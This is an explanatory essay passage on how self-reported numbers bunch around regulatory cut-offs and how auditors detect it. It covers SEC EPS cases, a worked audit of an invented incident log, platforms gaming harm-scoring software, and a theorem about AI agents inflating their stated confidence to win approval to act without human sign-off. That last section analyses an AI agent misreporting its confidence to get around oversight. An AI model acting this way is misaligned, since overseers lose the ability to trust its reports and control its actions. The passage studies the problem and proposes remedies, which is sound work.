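Healthcare Services Group's late entries let it match forecasts, sometimes to the penny, according to the SEC's press release of August 2021. Mondaq's *SEC Enforcement's EPS Initiative Chalks Up Another One* reports that Gentex would have missed forecasts by one cent without its adjustment. Compliance Week's *All EPS Initiative articles* also lists Surgalign, a medical implant maker that agreed to pay $2 million. The first three companies in the table settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the evidence against them.

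These cases don't show how accurate the SEC's screen is, because they don't include companies that it flagged and then cleared. Outsiders can only guess what the screen looks for. *SEC Announces First “EPS Initiative” Enforcement Actions*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that Interface and Fulton had both met or slightly beaten forecasts for several quarters before a sharp drop in earnings, and suggests that this sequence might trigger an inquiry. The missing fours may therefore have had little to do with the choice of these two companies.

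### After the warning

An auditor of the invented incident log can follow a similar process. Before contacting the company about the bunching, the auditor should secure a complete copy of the log and note its latest hash, so that later edits can be detected. The auditor should then ask for the written scoring rules for all severities, because asking only about 7.0 would reveal the suspicion and give the company a chance to tailor its explanation.

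Next, the auditor uses the details in the log to recalculate the scores of the 110 incidents between 6.80 and 6.99. Suppose 96 match the recorded scores, but the other 14 come out at 7.0 or more. The edit history shows that someone lowered each of those 14 final scores in the week before the quarterly report, without changing the details or giving a reason.

If late edits are ordinary corrections, they should cross 7.0 about equally often in both directions. If staff lowered 14 scores across the line that week and raised only 2, the probability that at least 14 of the 16 would go down by chance is 137 / 65,536, or about 0.2%. As a placebo test, the auditor can count the edits that crossed 6.0. If 8 went down and 7 went up, a general habit of lowering scores late in the quarter is a poor explanation for the imbalance at 7.0. The auditor can also look for edits that staff undid after the report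 went out, as Interface partly did with its consultant's bonus.

The auditor should interview employees after this work, when there are particular incidents to ask about. It helps to interview the people who made the edits before their managers, and to include some incidents well away from the cut-off. If someone says that a supplier corrected the number of affected users, there should be a message from the supplier. The auditor should also try to find documents that confirm any claim that a manager wanted fewer reports, since employees sometimes blame each other.

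The 14 edits leave about 16 of the estimated 30 moved incidents unexplained. Recalculating the scores can't reveal a false input, such as an 80-minute outage entered as 55 minutes, because the arithmetic is correct. To find false inputs, the auditor needs to check them against server records and complaints, using a sample large enough to estimate how many scores are wrong. The company should then see the evidence and have a chance to respond before the auditor writes a conclusion.

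### Wording the conclusion

The wording should claim only what the evidence supports. If the auditor has the bunching and nothing else:

> The log contains about 30 more incidents just below 7.0, and about 30 fewer just above it, than we would expect from a smooth distribution. We have not established the cause. This pattern does not show that any particular score is false.

If the recalculation failed and the company could not explain why:

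> For 14 incidents, the company's documented method gives a score of 7.0 or more, but the company recorded a lower score. It has not provided a reason that we could verify. We consider these scores unsupported and have reached no conclusion about why staff changed them.

If documents also show the purpose:

> The company did not report 14 incidents that its own method required it to report. Staff lowered the scores after calculating them, and written instructions from a manager show that the purpose was to avoid reporting. The company's reply is attached.

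The second wording is often enough for a regulator to demand a corrected report. The third is an accusation that people acted deliberately, so it needs evidence about those people. The regulator or a court decides whether they broke the law. With all three wordings, the auditor should keep the incidents identified by name separate from any estimate for the rest of the log.

### How reporters adapt

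Once companies know about a test, they can prepare for it. AlixPartners advises companies to run the missing-fours test on their own past results, because the SEC may do so too. This could help a company find weak controls, but a dishonest company could also use it to look honest. The study's score returns to zero as soon as a single 4 appears in the period, so the company would only have to leave one 4 unchanged in a quarter when an extra cent doesn't matter. There is no public evidence that any company has done this.

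Adaptation is better documented in pollution control, as with the American monitoring calendar and China's automatic stations.

Staff who know that an auditor will look for a surplus at 6.9 could spread the lowered scores between 5.0 and 6.9. In the invented log, that would add fewer than one incident to each narrow bin, too few to notice. But there would still be a shortage above the cut-off, with 90 incidents instead of the 120 expected from the curve. To hide that shortage, staff would also have to lower the scores of some much more severe incidents, and a large false change is easier to find in a back-check than a small one.

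Auditors can also make the test harder to prepare for by keeping the period secret as well as the sample. They can give the regulator a hash of the sealed analysis plan in advance, to show that they didn't choose the period afterwards to get a result they liked.

Another approach is to compare severity scores with other records of the same incidents. An incident's severity should be related to the number of complaints, the length of the outage and the hours staff spent on repairs. Someone can change a 7.3 to a 6.9 in seconds, but changing all the other records to match takes much longer and usually involves other departments. If incidents scored 6.9 typically need as much repair work as those scored 7.3, the auditor has a sign of altered scores that doesn't depend on the shape of the histogram.

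### When the metric falls and the harm doesn't

Some ways of improving a metric leave no false record. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) examines platforms that have to limit how much harmful content they recommend to protected users such as children. An auditor uses software to score each item from 0 to 1 and checks that the average score of what users see stays below a limit. The platform can often show the same harmful content with a different caption or wording that gets a much lower score.

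Their main example has four harmless items and three harmful ones, each harmful item in an original and an altered version. One harmful item scores 0.95 in its original version and 0.15 in its altered version, although the harm is identical. Even if the average score must not exceed 0.10, the platform can recommend only harmful content, because one altered version scores exactly 0.10.

Burnat and Davidson's repair is to group versions that mean the same thing and give each of them the highest score in its group. Switching versions then gains the platform nothing. In the example, the platform's most profitable choice under each limit changes as follows:

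| Limit on the average score | Harmful share, versions scored separately | Harmful share, highest score in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 1.2% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 7.4% |

The repair also gives a guarantee that holds whatever the platform chooses:

H ≤ M / α + η

Here, H is the true share of harmful content, M is the repaired average score, and α is the highest score in the harmful group that the software detects least well. The term η is an upper limit on the error from wrong labels or wrong grouping. In the example, α is 0.85 and η is zero, so a limit of 0.20 means at most 0.20 / 0.85 ≈ 24% of the content is harmful.

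The guarantee depends on the quality of the groups and the software. If the software gives a low score to every version of some harmful item, say 0.05 at most, the formula allows a harmful share of up to 400%, so it sets no limit. If the auditor has labelled even one harmful version harmless, the platform could show only that version, so high average label accuracy is not enough. The method also assumes a published list of versions and doesn't cover any outside it. Burnat and Davidson tested it only on artificial data.

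The same idea could limit discretion in measurement in other reports. The developer whose two permitted estimates of training compute were 9.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP would have to report the higher one. The drawback is that some models that were really below the cut-off would then be subject to the full duties.

### A theorem about self-reported numbers

In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that states how confident it is of succeeding at a task and may act without human approval if that number is high enough. The agent loses points when its stated confidence differs from its true chance of success, and gains from approval. They proved that if the agent's best action on some tasks is too unreliable to qualify, it can't always do all three of the following: choose the best action, report its true confidence and act without approval.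 Kwon cites the theorem as proof of a broader claim, that a threshold on a self-reported number can't be a basis for authority.

The reason is simple arithmetic. An agent with true chance p, below the cut-off r₀, gains by reporting exactly r₀ whenever

V > (r₀ − p)²

where V is the value of approval relative to the penalty for inaccuracy. With V = 0.04 and a cut-off of 0.90, every agent with a true chance between 0.70 and 0.90 reports 0.90. The result is bunching on the favourable side, which here is above the line.

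Lovén and colleagues also proved that a sharp cut-off can still select the right agents. If the overseer wants to approve only agents with a true chance of at least 0.75, it can set the cut-off at 0.95, because agents at 0.75 or above find it worthwhile to claim 0.95 and those below don't. The decisions are then correct even though many of the reports are false. This works only if the overseer knows V and V is about the same for every agent. If V is too large, even a cut-off of 1 is too low. Companies' reasons for avoiding an AI law differ widely, so a regulator could hardly calculate the right adjustment for training compute. Also, a company that misstates its compute faces a penalty only if someone checks.

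The theorem bears on a popular proposal to reduce bunching by letting duties rise gradually. A developer slightly over 10^25 FLOP might start with one extra evaluation and take on more as its compute grew, so it would have much less to gain from reporting 9.9 × 10^24. But in Lovén and colleagues' model, a rule that rises in a straight line leads every agent to exaggerate by about the same small amount (0.02 when V = 0.04 and the chance of approval equals the stated confidence), which leaves no jump for a density test to find. The rule also selects less accurately than the best sharp cut-off.

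Detecting it in other ways also takes a lot of data. By their formula, about 150 outcomes are enough to detect an exaggeration of 0.20 with error rates of 5%, but detecting an exaggeration of 0.05 takes about 2,400. A regulator that introduces gradual duties should therefore expect to rely more on back-checks and outside records.

Lovén and colleagues' other remedy is to take the number from someone who gains nothing from approval. In their model, a separate critic that knows the agent's true chance of success, and loses points only for inaccuracy, has no reason to exaggerate. If the critic's estimates are somewhat wrong, the errors matter only near the cut-off, where a small one can change the decision. Gujarat's reform of its pollution audits worked in a similar way.
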